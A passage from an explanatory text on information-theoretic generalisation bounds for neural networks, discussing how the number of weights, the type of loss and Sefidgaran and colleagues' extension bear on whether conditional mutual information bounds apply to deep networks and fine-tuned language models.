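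The number of weights matters too. For 50,000 examples, N² log N is about 27 billion, more than 10,000 times the number of weights in the small Inception network. Language models are even further from this condition during their main training, because they see far more tokens than they have weights. But when a model with 7 billion weights is fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, it has several times N² log N weights, ignoring constants, although it starts from weights that already contain most of what it needs.

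The kind of loss also matters. Attias and colleagues note that CMI can give nearly the best possible guarantees for binary classification when some function in the class labels everything correctly and the loss counts mistakes. The convex counterexamples rely on a loss that can change very slightly for each memorised example. Cross-entropy can do this too, so a deep network could in principle retain a small amount of information about every training image with little effect on its performance on new ones.

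Sefidgaran and colleagues extended their method to losses that depend on the weights through a single inner product, including non-convex ones. Their limit on the gap then shrinks only as 1/N^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. A deep network doesn't fit this form because it multiplies many layers of weights together. Sefidgaran and colleagues leave open whether the method extends to more general learning problems.
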